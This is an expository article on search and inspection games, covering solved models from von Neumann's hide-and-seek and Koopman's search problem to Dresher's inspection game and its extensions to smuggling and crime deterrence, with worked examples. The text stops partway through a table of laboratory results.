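# Search games and inspection games: Shmuel Gal's solved models, their forerunners and their extensions

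## What a search game is, and the first solved cases up to 1953

A search game is a mathematical model in which a hider picks a place (or, in some versions, a path) and a searcher tries to find him quickly or with high probability. For example, one child hides in one of three boxes, and another opens the boxes until she finds him. The best place to hide depends on how the searcher looks, and the best way to look depends on where the hider tends to go, so the problem belongs to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a related model, the inspection game, an inspector who can check only a few times faces someone who may break a rule.

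Shmuel Gal, a mathematician born in 1940, became a professor of statistics at Haifa in Israel. In the 1970s he solved several of the central search games, including the search of a branching road network and the "princess and monster" game, in which both players move in the dark. His book *Search Games* came out in 1980. The first search games are older than his work, though, and the boxes are enough to explain the basic ideas.

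### Strategies, payoff and value

Suppose both children plan in advance and in secret. A pure strategy is one definite plan. The hider's is a choice of box, and the searcher's is an order in which to open the boxes. The payoff is a number that depends on both plans, and for now it is the number of boxes the searcher opens, including the right one. The hider wants this number to be high and the searcher wants it to be low. Whatever one gains the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game.

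Pure strategies do badly in this game. If the searcher always works from left to right, a hider who notices will choose the right-hand box, and she will need three openings every time. If the hider always chooses the middle box, she opens it first. Each player does better with a mixed strategy, a random choice among plans with stated probabilities. When players use mixed strategies, "payoff" means the expected payoff, the average over the random choices.

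If the searcher picks one of the six possible orders at random, the hider's box is equally likely to come first, second or third, so she opens (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 boxes on average, wherever he hides. If the hider picks his box at random, she also opens 2 on average, whatever order she follows, as long as she never opens a box twice. The searcher can therefore guarantee an average payoff of at most 2, and the hider can guarantee at least 2, whatever the other does. This number is the value of the game. With n boxes it is (n + 1)/2.

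Does every zero-sum game have a value? The most that the hider can guarantee is never more than the least to which the searcher can hold him, but it is not obvious that the two numbers coincide. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they do whenever each side has finitely many pure strategies. Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem to Zero-Sum Games*, write this minimax theorem as

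max_p min_q pᵀMq = min_q max_p pᵀMq,

where M is the table of payoffs, p lists the probabilities with which one player chooses the rows and q the probabilities with which the other chooses the columns.

The three-box argument is also the pattern for most proofs about search games. When the payoff is a time or a count that the searcher wants to keep low, any search strategy gives an upper bound on the value, which is the highest payoff a hider could get against it. Any hiding strategy gives a lower bound, which is the lowest payoff a searcher could get against it. For example, always opening the boxes from left to right proves only that the value is at most 3, and always hiding in the middle box proves only that it is at least 1. When a search strategy and a hiding strategy give the same bound, both are optimal and the game counts as solved. The two bounds are the whole proof, so it does not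 matter how the strategies were found.

A good way to find them is to look for an equalizing strategy, a mixed strategy that leaves the opponent indifferent among their options. Both random draws above are equalizing. An equalizing strategy establishes only one of the two bounds. An optimal strategy may also leave some of the opponent's options strictly worse than others, as in von Neumann's game below.

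For a small game, a computer can find the value and the optimal strategies by linear programming, the maximization of a linear quantity under linear constraints. This becomes harder as the game grows. With ten boxes the searcher has 3,628,800 possible orders, and on a network of roads she has infinitely many possible walks. Much of the theory therefore consists of finding strategies simple enough to describe in a sentence and check by hand.

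### Two payoffs

Most search games use one of two payoffs. The first is the time to discovery, which suits a searcher who can continue until she finds the hider. The three-box game uses a version of this payoff, and *An Introduction to Search Games* (Lidbetter, 2022) uses it for the search of a network, a problem that goes back to the American mathematician Rufus Isaacs in 1965. The second is the probability of discovery, the natural choice when the searcher has a limited number of looks and may never find the hider.

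The searcher now wants a high payoff, so the bounds are reversed: her strategies give lower bounds on the value and the hider's give upper bounds. Suppose there are three boxes and she can look in only one. If she chooses a box at random, she finds the hider with probability 1/3 wherever he is, so the value is at least 1/3. If he hides at random, she finds him with probability 1/3 wherever she looks, so the value is at most 1/3 and therefore equals 1/3.

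### Koopman's problem, a search without an opponent

The mathematics of search began without games. Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, a survey of the field, dates academic search theory from *Search and Screening* (1946), in which Bernard Koopman set out methods that the US Navy had developed for hunting German submarines. The problem that bears his name, which he published in 1957, concerns the division of a limited effort. A target lies in cell i with probability p_i, and the searcher knows these probabilities. She has a total effort Φ, say of flying hours, and spends φ_i of it in cell i, where it detects a target that is present with probability 1 − exp(−φ_i). Each further hour in the same cell thus adds less than the one before. She wants to maximize

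Σ p_i (1 − exp(−φ_i)), with the φ_i adding up to Φ.

The solution is φ_i = log(p_i/λ) in every cell where p_i exceeds a threshold λ, and no effort elsewhere, with λ chosen so that the total effort is Φ. The chance that the target is in cell i and the search has missed it is p_i exp(−φ_i), and the rule lowers this chance to λ in every cell she searches. For example, if three cells have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and the total effort is log 2, about 0.69, all of it goes into the first cell. This cuts the remaining chance there from 1/2 to 1/4, the same as in the other two, and she detects the target with probability 1/4.

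In Koopman's problem, the p_i are given. A submarine commander who knew the plan and could choose his cell would move to the second one, where the searcher puts no effort. Against such a target she should divide her effort equally, which detects him with probability 1 − exp(−Φ/3), about 0.21, whichever cell he chooses. If he picks his cell uniformly at random, no other division of her effort does better, so 0.21 is the value of the game in which the target chooses his cell. The detection probability falls from 0.25 because she faces an opponent instead of a known distribution.

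Hohzaki notes that Philip Morse and George Kimball's 1951 textbook *Methods of Operations Research* already applied game theory to aircraft guarding a narrow stretch of water against submarines.

### One look in one of n cells

The simplest game with unequal hiding places can be solved completely in a few lines. The hider picks one of n cells, and the searcher looks once, in one cell. If he is in cell i and she looks there, she finds him with probability α_i, which is greater than 0 but may be less than 1 because some cells are dark or cluttered. The payoff is the probability of discovery.

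Let the searcher look in cell i with probability s_i. A hider in cell i then runs a risk of s_i α_i, and he will go wherever that product is smallest. She wants the smallest product to be as large as possible, so she should make all the products equal: if one cell had a larger product than the rest, she could move a little probability from it to the others and raise the minimum. Hence s_i = v/α_i for some number v, and because the probabilities add up to 1,

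v = 1/Σ(1/α_i).

The hider reasons in the same way. If he hides in cell i with probability h_i, a look there succeeds with probability h_i α_i, and the searcher will look where this is largest. He minimizes the largest product by making all the products equal, which gives h_i = v/α_i with the same v. Since the searcher can guarantee a success probability of at least v and the hider can hold it to at most v, v is the value of the game. Both players choose cell i with the same probability, which is proportional to 1/α_i.

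With four cells and α = (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4), the weights are 1, 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 9. Each player therefore chooses the cells with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, and the value is 1/9. A hider in the last cell, for instance, is found with probability 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/9. A searcher who chose every cell with probability 1/4 would find a hider in the last cell with probability only 1/16. A hider who did the same would be found with probability 1/4 by a searcher who always looked in the first cell.

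It may seem odd that the searcher looks most often where looking works worst. She has to, because the hider would otherwise settle there. For the same reason a better detector is worth most in the worst cell: raising the last α from 1/4 to 1/2 lifts the value from 1/9 to 1/7, while raising one of the middle ones from 1/2 to 1 lifts it only to 1/8. (Several looks at the same cells make a harder game, since the searcher must then also decide which cells to combine.)

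Hohzaki states the game slightly differently, with a look that never fails and a reward of α_i for finding the hider in cell i. The expected payoffs and the solution are the same. He adds that von Neumann treated this game as a preliminary to a larger one.

### Von Neumann's hide-and-seek

The larger game came out of the assignment problem. There are n people and n jobs, person i is worth b_ij in job j, and the goal is to give each person one job so that the total worth is as large as possible. Von Neumann spoke about the problem in a game theory seminar at Princeton on 26 October 1951, according to Schrijver's *On the History of Combinatorial Optimization (Till 1960)* (2005), and published his paper in 1953.

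Von Neumann turned the optimal assignment problem into a game of hide-and-seek on a square board. The hider picks one square, and the searcher picks a whole row or column. If her row or column contains his square, he pays her. Otherwise nobody pays. Later accounts differ on the details, so the payment here is from a short note that George Dantzig, who had read the paper before it was in print, circulated in July 1952. *Comments on J. von Neumann's "The Problem of Optimal Assignment..."* (Dantzig, 1952) gives the payment for square (i, j) as a_ij = 1/b_ij, where b_ij is the worth of person i in job j.

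The solution uses the best assignment, whose total worth is S. This assignment marks n squares on the board, exactly one in each row and one in each column. The hider chooses each marked square with probability b_ij/S. Any line the searcher picks contains one marked square, where she finds him with probability b_ij/S and collects 1/b_ij. He can therefore limit his expected payment to 1/S, whichever line she picks.

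The searcher's strategy rests on a theorem that the Hungarian mathematician Jenő Egerváry proved in 1931. It guarantees nonnegative numbers u_i for the people and w_j for the jobs that add up to S, with u_i + w_j at least b_ij for every pair. She picks row i with probability u_i/S and column j with probability w_j/S. Her line then contains square (i, j) with probability (u_i + w_j)/S, which is at least b_ij/S, so a hider there pays at least 1/S on average, and the value of the game is 1/S.

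Flood (1968), in *The Hide and Seek Game of Von Neumann*, gives a proof along these lines and a two-by-two example, with payments of 2 and 10 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. The worths are the reciprocals of the payments. One assignment totals 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the other 1/10 + 1 = 11/10. The value of the game is the reciprocal of the larger total, 10/11. The searcher picks the second row with probability 5/11, the first column with probability 5/11, the second column with probability 1/11, and never picks the first row.

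| Square (row, column) | Payment | Worth | Hider hides here | Searcher's line contains it | Average payment to searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/11 | 10/11 |
| (1, 2) | 10 | 1/10 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 10/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 6/11 | 12/11 |

The hider uses the square where he loses 10 if found, but only once in eleven games. He avoids the last square, the exception to equalizing mentioned earlier, because the searcher's strategy makes it strictly worse for him.

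Schrijver's history describes the hider's solution as a minimum-cost assignment, which must be a slip. The hider loses one divided by the total, so he wants the total to be as large as possible. *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (Dulmage and Peck, 1956) also gives von Neumann's value as one over the largest sum.

The reciprocals in the formula arise as they do in the one-look game. On the n marked squares, the payment a_ij plays the part that α_i played in the cells, and the hider again weights each square by 1/a_ij. Here he also chooses which n squares to use, and he takes the set that gives the lowest value. Adler and colleagues reach the same point through linear programming, where dividing by the worths rescales the constraints of the assignment problem into the payoff table of a game.

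Von Neumann was also interested in using the game to solve the assignment problem. Every optimal strategy for the hider is a mixture of strategies that come from best assignments, so a solution of the game can be used to find a best assignment. Ten people and ten jobs allow 3,628,800 assignments, but the table of the game has only 20 lines and 100 squares. According to the transcript of his talk, the number of steps is "a moderate power of n", far below the number of assignments, though Schrijver finds no further argument for this in the transcript.

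Dulmage and Peck extended the game to an infinite board, where the 1928 theorem no longer applies, and proved that it still has a value. If the payments stay below some fixed limit, the value is zero, because the hider can spread his choice over enough squares to make the expected payment on every line as small as he likes. If the payment in square (i, j) is 2 raised to the larger of i and j, the payments on distant squares are too large for this to work, and the value is 1.

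## Dresher's inspection game of 1962 and its exact solution

Unlike the hider in von Neumann's game, who has to hide somewhere, an inspectee (the person or state that an inspector checks) can choose to do nothing wrong. He can often also see the inspector's visits and work out how many she has left. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, built a model with both features. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), he considered an agreement that lets an inspector examine only a fixed number of items or events. These could be products from an assembly line, if the agreement limits military production, or seismic events, if it bans nuclear tests. Choosing a sample becomes a game because, unlike in ordinary sampling, the other side may arrange the items to mislead the inspector.

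Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call it the earliest known inspection game that unfolds over time.

### One period at a time

There are n periods and the inspector has m inspections to use in them, at most one per period. The inspectee may violate the agreement in one period or not at all. He sees every inspection as it happens. In each period the two decide at the same moment, she whether to inspect and he whether to violate. If she inspects in the period in which he violates, she always catches him. She then wins 1, he loses 1 and the game ends. If he violates while she is not inspecting, he wins 1 and she loses 1. If he never violates, both get 0. (Later models drop the assumption that the game is zero-sum.)

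Write v(n, m) for the value of this game to the inspector. If the inspectee acts legally now, the players go on to a game with one period fewer, and with one inspection fewer if she has just used one. The current period is therefore a game with two choices on each side, and these payoffs to the inspector:

| | Inspectee acts legally | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n−1, m−1) | 1 |
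| Inspector does not inspect | v(n−1, m) | −1 |

If no inspections remain, the inspectee violates safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. If an inspection remains for every period, the inspector can use them all, so the inspectee acts legally and v(n, n) = 0.

In between, both players have to choose at random, because no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If she is certain to inspect, he acts legally, but if he is certain to act legally, she prefers to save the inspection for later. If she is certain to save it, he violates, and if he is certain to violate, she prefers to inspect.

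With two periods and one inspection, suppose she inspects in the first period with probability p. If he violates at once, he wins 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 1 with probability p, an average of 1 − 2p. If he waits, he will know in the second period whether she has used her inspection and will violate only if she has, so waiting earns him p on average. She minimizes the larger of these two averages by making them equal, which gives p = 1/3. He then gains 1/3 on average, so v(2, 1) = −1/3.

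The inspectee reasons the same way and violates in the first period with probability 1/3. When both play this way, he gets away with a violation with probability 4/9, is caught with probability 1/9, and never violates with probability 4/9.

The same calculation works for longer games. If A stands for v(n−1, m−1) and C for v(n−1, m), the value is

v(n, m) = (A + C) / (2 + C − A).

We can calculate the values by hand, starting from the shortest game. With three periods and one inspection, A is −1 and C is v(2, 1) = −1/3, so the value is (−4/3)/(8/3) = −1/2. With three periods and two inspections, A is −1/3 and C is 0, so the value is −1/7. The game with four periods and two inspections can lead to either of these two games, so A = −1/2, C = −1/7 and the value is (−9/14)/(33/14) = −3/11.

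### The closed form

Dresher found a formula that gives the value directly. Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and let

s(n, m) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m),

which is the number of ways to choose at most m periods out of n. Then

v(n, m) = −C(n−1, m) / s(n, m),

and the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

p = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m).

With four periods and two inspections, s(4, 2) = 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, C(3, 2) = 3 and s(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4. The value of the game is therefore −3/11, and the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 4/11.

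The proof is by induction on the number of periods, as is the proof of a more general result in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016). Dresher's case relies mainly on Pascal's rule, C(n, i) = C(n−1, i−1) + C(n−1, i), which holds because a choice of i periods either includes the current period or leaves it out. Summing the rule over i from 0 to m gives s(n, m) = s(n−1, m−1) + s(n−1, m), so the probability of not inspecting is 1 − p = s(n−1, m) / s(n, m).

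Suppose first that the inspectee violates now. The inspector's average payoff is p − (1 − p), which equals

(s(n−1, m−1) − s(n−1, m)) / s(n, m).

The two sums in the numerator differ only in the term C(n−1, m), so the payoff is −C(n−1, m) / s(n, m), which matches the formula.

Now suppose that he acts legally. Her average payoff is p v(n−1, m−1) + (1 − p) v(n−1, m). Assume that the formula already holds for n − 1 periods and insert it. The sums s(n−1, m−1) and s(n−1, m) cancel, and what remains is

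−(C(n−2, m−1) + C(n−2, m)) / s(n, m),

which by Pascal's rule is again −C(n−1, m) / s(n, m). The formula also gives the right values in the two boundary situations, −1 without inspections and 0 with an inspection for every period, so the induction has a starting point.

Her strategy is thus equalizing and guarantees her v(n, m), which gives one of the two bounds. The other bound requires an equalizing strategy for the inspectee, which exists as long as the preferences are cyclic. The only part of the cycle that needs checking is that an extra inspection is always worth saving, in other words that v(n−1, m) is higher than v(n−1, m−1). Going from m − 1 to m inspections multiplies the numerator by (n−1−m)/m and the denominator by more than (n−m)/m, so the inspector's loss shrinks. When both players use their equalizing strategies, the payoff equals both bounds, so the bounds agree.

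The counting in the formula also gives the inspector a way to play. She can list every set of at most m periods, including the empty set, draw one with equal probability, and inspect in exactly those periods. With four periods and two inspections there are eleven such sets, and four of them contain the first period, so she inspects there with probability 4/11. The probabilities in later periods are also correct. After a first-period inspection, for example, the sets still possible are the empty set and the three single periods that remain, so she inspects in each of those periods with probability 1/4. The draw may leave some inspections unused, but it guarantees her the same value. Once she has enough inspections for all the remaining periods, she loses nothing by using them.

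Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, rescale the payoffs so that the inspector gets 1 for catching a violator, 1/2 if there is no violation and 0 if a violation goes undetected. The value of the game is then also the probability with which the inspector should inspect now. The inspectee should act legally with probability equal to the value of the current game divided by the value of the game with one period fewer and the same number of inspections. With four periods and two inspections, this is (4/11)/(3/7) = 28/33, so he should violate immediately with probability 5/33.

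| Periods | Inspections | Value to inspector | She inspects now | Even spread | He violates now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | −1/7 | 3/7 | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 1 | −3/5 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 2 | −3/11 | 4/11 | 1/2 | 5/33 |
| 4 | 3 | −1/15 | 7/15 | 3/4 | 1/15 |

### Why the inspector holds back

The column "even spread" shows m/n, the probability of an inspection now if every choice of m periods were equally likely. In every row the inspector should inspect now with a lower probability than that, although an even spread seems the natural way to use a limited number of inspections.

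If the inspector spreads two inspections evenly at random over four periods and the inspectee cannot see them, she catches a violator half the time whichever period he chooses, and he gains nothing on average. In Dresher's game he sees each inspection, so against the even spread he should wait until the last period. With probability 1/2, both inspections have already taken place, and he can violate without risk. Otherwise he knows that the last period will be inspected, so he acts legally and loses nothing. His average gain is 1/2, compared with 3/11 when she plays optimally. To bring his gain down to 3/11, she has to use fewer inspections early, so that one is more likely to remain late in the game. Avenhaus and Krieger compare the games with and without visible inspections and find that the inspectee gains more when he can see them. With two periods and one inspection, his average gain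 rises from 0 to 1/3.

This effect arises only if the inspectee can both see the inspections and choose never to violate. Ferguson and Melolidakis cover the case in which he has to violate in some period. If he waits until the last period, he must violate then, so an inspection in that period catches him. The inspector now does best to spread the inspections evenly over the periods, and with four periods and two inspections the value is 0 on Dresher's scale. The option of never violating is therefore worth 3/11 to the inspectee.

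The inspectee's ability to watch for inspections and act legally helps him only because he loses something if caught. In von Stengel's version, a violator who is caught loses b, which is 1 in Dresher's game. If b is 0, inspecting every period with equal probability is optimal. With a single inspection, the inspector makes the last period 1 + b times as likely to be inspected as each of the others. With three periods and b = 1, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

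With two inspections in four periods, the inspection probabilities also rise towards the end. If the inspector checks every remaining period once she has enough inspections left to do so, she inspects the four periods with probabilities 4/11, 4/11, 6/11 and 8/11.

An inspector with fewer inspections than periods keeps the probability of an immediate inspection below 1/2. At 1/2, the inspectee would gain nothing on average from an immediate violation and could always do better by waiting. With nine inspections for ten periods, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 511/1023, whereas spreading the inspections evenly would make it 9/10. Her expected loss is still very small, since the value of that game is −1/1023.

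### What the inspector does not know

The payoff table for one period assumes that the inspector learns whether the inspectee violated even when she does not inspect. If he violates in such a period, the game ends and she loses 1. If he acts legally, they go on to a game with n − 1 periods and m inspections. The calculation treats the two cases separately, but it is hard to see how she could tell them apart without inspecting. According to von Stengel, Harold Kuhn, who worked on a related inspection game in 1963, had already noted that a period-by-period description of this kind assumes such knowledge.

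In Dresher's game the assumption does not affect the solution. An inspectee who has violated successfully will not violate again, and the inspector has lost 1 whatever she does afterwards. Her later choices matter only if he has not yet violated, so she can always act as if he has not. For example, if she skips the first of four periods with two inspections in hand, she should inspect in the second with probability 3/7, which is optimal if he has not yet violated and makes no difference if he has.

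Avenhaus and Krieger draw the game with two periods and one inspection as a tree in which the inspector cannot tell certain positions apart. In the second period she cannot tell whether a violation has already occurred, but she has no decision left to make, since she has either one inspection for the one remaining period or none.

The argument depends on the rule that the inspectee violates only once. If he could violate again after a success, the inspector's later choices would still matter, and her optimal probability of inspecting might depend on how many violations he had left.

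### The inspectee who violates as often as he can

Dresher also solved a case with repeated violations, in von Stengel's account of the memorandum. The inspectee wins 1 for every violation that the inspector misses, and he keeps these gains. If she catches him, he pays 1 and the game ends. He will not violate more than n − m times, because with more violations than uninspected periods she would be certain to catch him. The value to the inspector is now

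−C(n, m+1) / s(n, m).

With two periods and one inspection, the inspectee has room for only one violation, so the value is still −1/3. The value falls from −1/2 to −3/4 with three periods and one inspection, and from −3/11 to −4/11 with four periods and two inspections.

The inspection probabilities do not change. With three periods and one inspection, she still inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If he violates in that period, she catches him and wins 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise she loses 1 and faces a game worth −1/3, so her average payoff is 1/4 − 3/4 × 4/3 = −3/4. If he acts legally, an inspection lets him violate in both remaining periods without being caught, while no inspection leaves a game worth −1/3. Her average payoff is then −2/4 − 3/4 × 1/3, which is also −3/4.

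Here the inspector doesn't need to know whether the inspectee violated in an uninspected period, but for a different reason. After such a period, n − 1 periods and m inspections remain, and the inspectee will violate as often as he can whether or not he has just done so. She loses 1 for a violation she missed, but the rest of the game is unchanged.

Accounts of the memorandum disagree about how much of this Dresher saw. Von Stengel writes that Dresher gave the values but did not compute the inspection probabilities, or he would have noticed that they coincide. This coincidence later made it possible to solve games with any number of violations. Ferguson and Melolidakis credit Dresher with the optimal strategies as well, and they describe his other case as the one in which the inspectee must violate once. RAND's abstract of the memorandum is consistent with their account of the strategies,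 since it mentions "optimal sampling procedures" that depend on the number of inspections and the number of items. It refers only to some variations on the model, so which other case Dresher solved is unclear from the abstract. Von Stengel adds that Sakaguchi later proved the formulas for single and repeated violations, apparently independently of Dresher.

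## Inspection after Dresher: commitment, repeated violations and smuggling, 1963 to 2026

In Dresher's game the inspector wins when she catches a violator, but for a state that signed a treaty to prevent violations, a caught violation means the treaty has failed. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, therefore gave the two sides payoffs that are not exactly opposite. He also let the inspector announce her mixed strategy in advance. The inspectee has promised to comply, so he cannot openly threaten to violate the treaty.

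### An inspector who announces her plan

Take Dresher's game with two periods and one inspection, and change one payoff: catching a violator now costs the inspector 1/2, which is worse for her than no violation but better than a missed one. In the first period the two sides face these payoffs, with the inspector's first:

| | Inspectee acts legally | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 1 | −1/2, −1 |
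| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The top left entry is −1, 1 because the inspectee then violates safely in the second period.

Without an announcement, both choose at random. She inspects with probability 1/3, which makes him indifferent, as in Dresher's game. He must also make her indifferent, and because catching him is now worth less to her, he violates in the first period with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. On average he gains 1/3 and she loses 2/3.

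Now suppose she commits to a random device that orders an inspection in the first period with probability 0.34. If he violates at once, he gains 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 on average. If he waits, he gains 1 if the inspection was used in the first period, so he gains 0.34 on average. He therefore acts legally in the first period, and her average loss is 0.34. At exactly 1/3 he is indifferent, and the solution has him act legally in the first period because she could make him strictly prefer this by raising the probability slightly. Announcing this commitment halves her loss, from 2/3 to 1/3, and leaves his gain unchanged.

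She must be bound by it. Otherwise, once she was sure that he would act legally in the first period, she would rather save the inspection for the second and lose nothing. He would expect this and violate. Von Stengel describes the device as a "roulette wheel" whose probability the other side can verify.

In longer games too, the inspectee acts legally while the inspector has an inspection left and violates once she has run out. She therefore never catches a violation, and how much she would lose from a caught one no longer matters. With four periods, two inspections and the payoffs above, the announcement cuts her loss from 12/17 (about 0.71) to 3/11 (about 0.27). He still gains 3/11, as in Dresher's game, because she uses the same inspection probabilities. A textbook chapter, *Inspector Leadership* (1996), treats credible announcements as a means of deterrence, and the idea returned after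 2007 in schedules for guarding airports and other targets.

### More than one violation

In 1963 Harold Kuhn had already added a third number to the game, the number of violations the inspectee intends. In his version, and in those of Sakaguchi and of Ferguson and Melolidakis, the game continues after the inspector catches a violation, and she learns after every period whether a violation took place.

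Sakaguchi found in 1977 and 1994 that the game's value with several violations is its value with one, multiplied by the number of violations. For Dresher's payoffs, he relied on a conjecture that both players randomize at every stage, and he did not specify the game's value when there are as many violations as periods. Ferguson and Melolidakis proved a similar statement that fills the gap left by the conjecture. They also pointed out that his solution is only one of many unless the missing value is specified, and they proposed a more natural way to set it, using a story about toxic waste.

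A polluter has a number of truckloads of waste to get rid of. He can dump one load a day in the river, paying 1 if the inspector is watching and nothing otherwise. The inspector can watch the river on only some of the days. Legal disposal costs q per load, with q between 0 and 1, and after the last day the inspector forces him to dispose legally of any loads left.

If he has as many loads as days, she should watch each day with probability q until she runs out of inspections or has enough for every remaining day. With 20 days, 20 loads, one inspection and q = 1/2, she uses the inspection on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with 20 periods and one inspection, that probability is 1/21.

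Unlike Dresher's inspectee, the polluter gains nothing by waiting. He has a load to deal with every day, and his choice today does not change what he faces tomorrow. He can either risk a fine of 1 if the inspector is watching or accept a certain cost of q, so he is indifferent when the probability that she is watching is q. Ferguson and Melolidakis left open the problem of finding a direct formula when the number of loads is between one and the number of days.

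### Von Stengel's general solution

In arms control, a violator who has been found out does not simply carry on, so von Stengel ends the game at the first detection. The inspectee intends k violations, at most one per period. The first earns him r_k, the second r_(k−1), and so on down to r_1 for the last, and he keeps what he has earned. If the inspector catches him, he pays b times the reward he was trying to get. Dresher's two cases have b = 1 and rewards of 1. With n periods and m inspections, let

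s(n, m) = C(n, 0) bᵐ + C(n, 1) bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m),

t(n, m, k) = r_k C(n−1, m) + r_(k−1) C(n−2, m) + … + r_1 C(n−k, m).

The value to the inspector is −t(n, m, k)/s(n, m). When she has some inspections but not enough for every period, she inspects in the current period with probability s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m).

Suppose a state needs three thefts of nuclear material to build a bomb. The first two are worth 1 each and the third, which completes the bomb, is worth 10. With four periods, one inspection and b = 1, s is 1 + 4 = 5 and t is 3 + 2 + 10 = 15, so the value is −3. If all three thefts were worth 1, t would be 6 and the value −6/5. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/5 in both games, even though she has much more at stake in the first game.

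Neither k nor the rewards appear in her inspection rule. This matters in practice because she may not know whether material is missing, how much more the other side wants or what it is worth to them. She can still play optimally if she knows the ratio b and how many periods and inspections remain.

The result depends on the penalty being proportional to the reward. Suppose there are three periods, one inspection, and two thefts worth 1 and then 10, but a caught thief always pays 1. If the inspector skips the first period, she should inspect in the second with probability 10/21 if the first theft has already happened, and with probability 1/3 if it has not. She cannot tell which is the case, and no single probability is right in both. Von Stengel proves that, if the inspectee's payoff depends only on how many violations succeed and whether he is caught, only proportional penalties avoid this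 problem. He looked for an intuitive reason why k drops out, but concluded that the algebraic proof was the best explanation he had.

Here too, the inspector benefits from announcing her plan in advance. She commits to the same probabilities, and the inspectee acts legally until she has no inspections left. He then takes as many of the remaining rewards as time allows.

### Customs and smugglers

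Inspection games were first applied to arms treaties, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to the disarmament problems of the 1960s. The next application was nuclear safeguards, the checks that civil plants do not divert material to weapons. Smuggling followed in 1976, when Thomas and Nisgav studied a customs service with one or two patrol boats.

If the smuggler has to cross on some night, customs should spread a single boat's patrols evenly over the nights, as the inspector did against an inspectee who had to violate. This holds even if the boat can miss him. If the boat can patrol on 5 of 20 nights and catches him with probability 0.6 when it is out on the night he crosses, it will catch him with an overall probability of 0.15.

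With two boats, customs must decide whether to send them out together. Suppose the smuggler must cross on one of two nights, and each boat can go out on only one of them. On the night he crosses, a boat alone catches him with probability 1/2, and two boats that search independently catch him with probability 3/4. Sending one boat each night catches him half the time, whichever night he chooses, but sending both on the same randomly chosen night catches him only 3/8 of the time. Boats can also help each other, for example if one drives him towards the other. If a pair always catches him on the night he crosses and a single boat does so with probability 2/5, customs should send them out together on a random night. This catches him half the time, against 2/5 if the boats go out separately.

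Thomas and Nisgav let boats differ in efficiency and number of patrol days, and solved their games numerically, stage by stage. Baston and Bostock found a closed formula for two boats in 1991, and Garnaev found one for three in 1994. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* by Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), Baston and Bostock let the capture probability depend on the number of boats, as in the example.

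### When each inspection costs money

In the games so far, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, and using them costs nothing. A police force or a tax office can often inspect as much as it likes, but has to pay for it. In 1989 the political scientist George Tsebelis used a game with costly inspections, in which each side makes a single decision, to argue that higher penalties do not reduce crime.

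The inspectee gains something from a violation and pays a penalty, larger than the gain, if the inspector checks him. She pays a cost for every inspection and receives a reward, larger than the cost, for every violation she finds. As in Dresher's game, both must randomize, and each must leave the other indifferent. If he violates with probability x, an inspection earns her x times the reward, minus the cost. She is indifferent when

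violation rate = inspection cost / reward for a catch.

He is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain, and therefore

inspection rate = gain / penalty.

The penalty appears only in the second formula, so doubling it halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. If violations fell after the increase, inspections would no longer be worthwhile, inspectors would stop checking, and violations would become attractive again. A larger reward for inspectors lowers the violation rate and leaves the inspection rate unchanged.

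Gary Becker's economic model of crime (1968) has the more familiar result that higher penalties deter crime. Becker treats the probability of detection as fixed, whereas in Tsebelis's game the inspectors adjust it.

The paradox depends on two assumptions, and both can fail. The first is that the penalty does not affect the inspector's payoff. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, she collects the fine when she catches a violator and loses an amount equal to the violator's profit when she misses a violation. If an inspection always detects a violation, the violation rate is the inspection cost divided by the sum of the profit and the fine. With a profit of 5 and a cost of 3, raising the fine from 10 to 25 cuts the violation rate from 20% to 10% and the inspection rate from 33% to 17%.

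The other assumption is that the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate. An authority that commits to inspecting slightly more often than the violator's gain divided by the penalty makes violation a losing choice for anyone who calculates correctly. A higher penalty then lets it deter violations with fewer inspections. Becker's fixed detection probability amounts to such a commitment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the game without commitment to model one AI system auditing another's answers.

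### Laboratory tests

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox with 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz, then half became inspectees and half inspectors for 30 periods. In each period the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. An inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one inspectee, and received 10 for uncovering a theft. The fine was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half, with the low fine first in one experiment and the high fine first in the other.

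The formulas predict theft in 50% of cases under both fines, and a fall in inspections from 5/6 (83%) to 5/25 (20%). The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the period averages.

| Experiment | Fine | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
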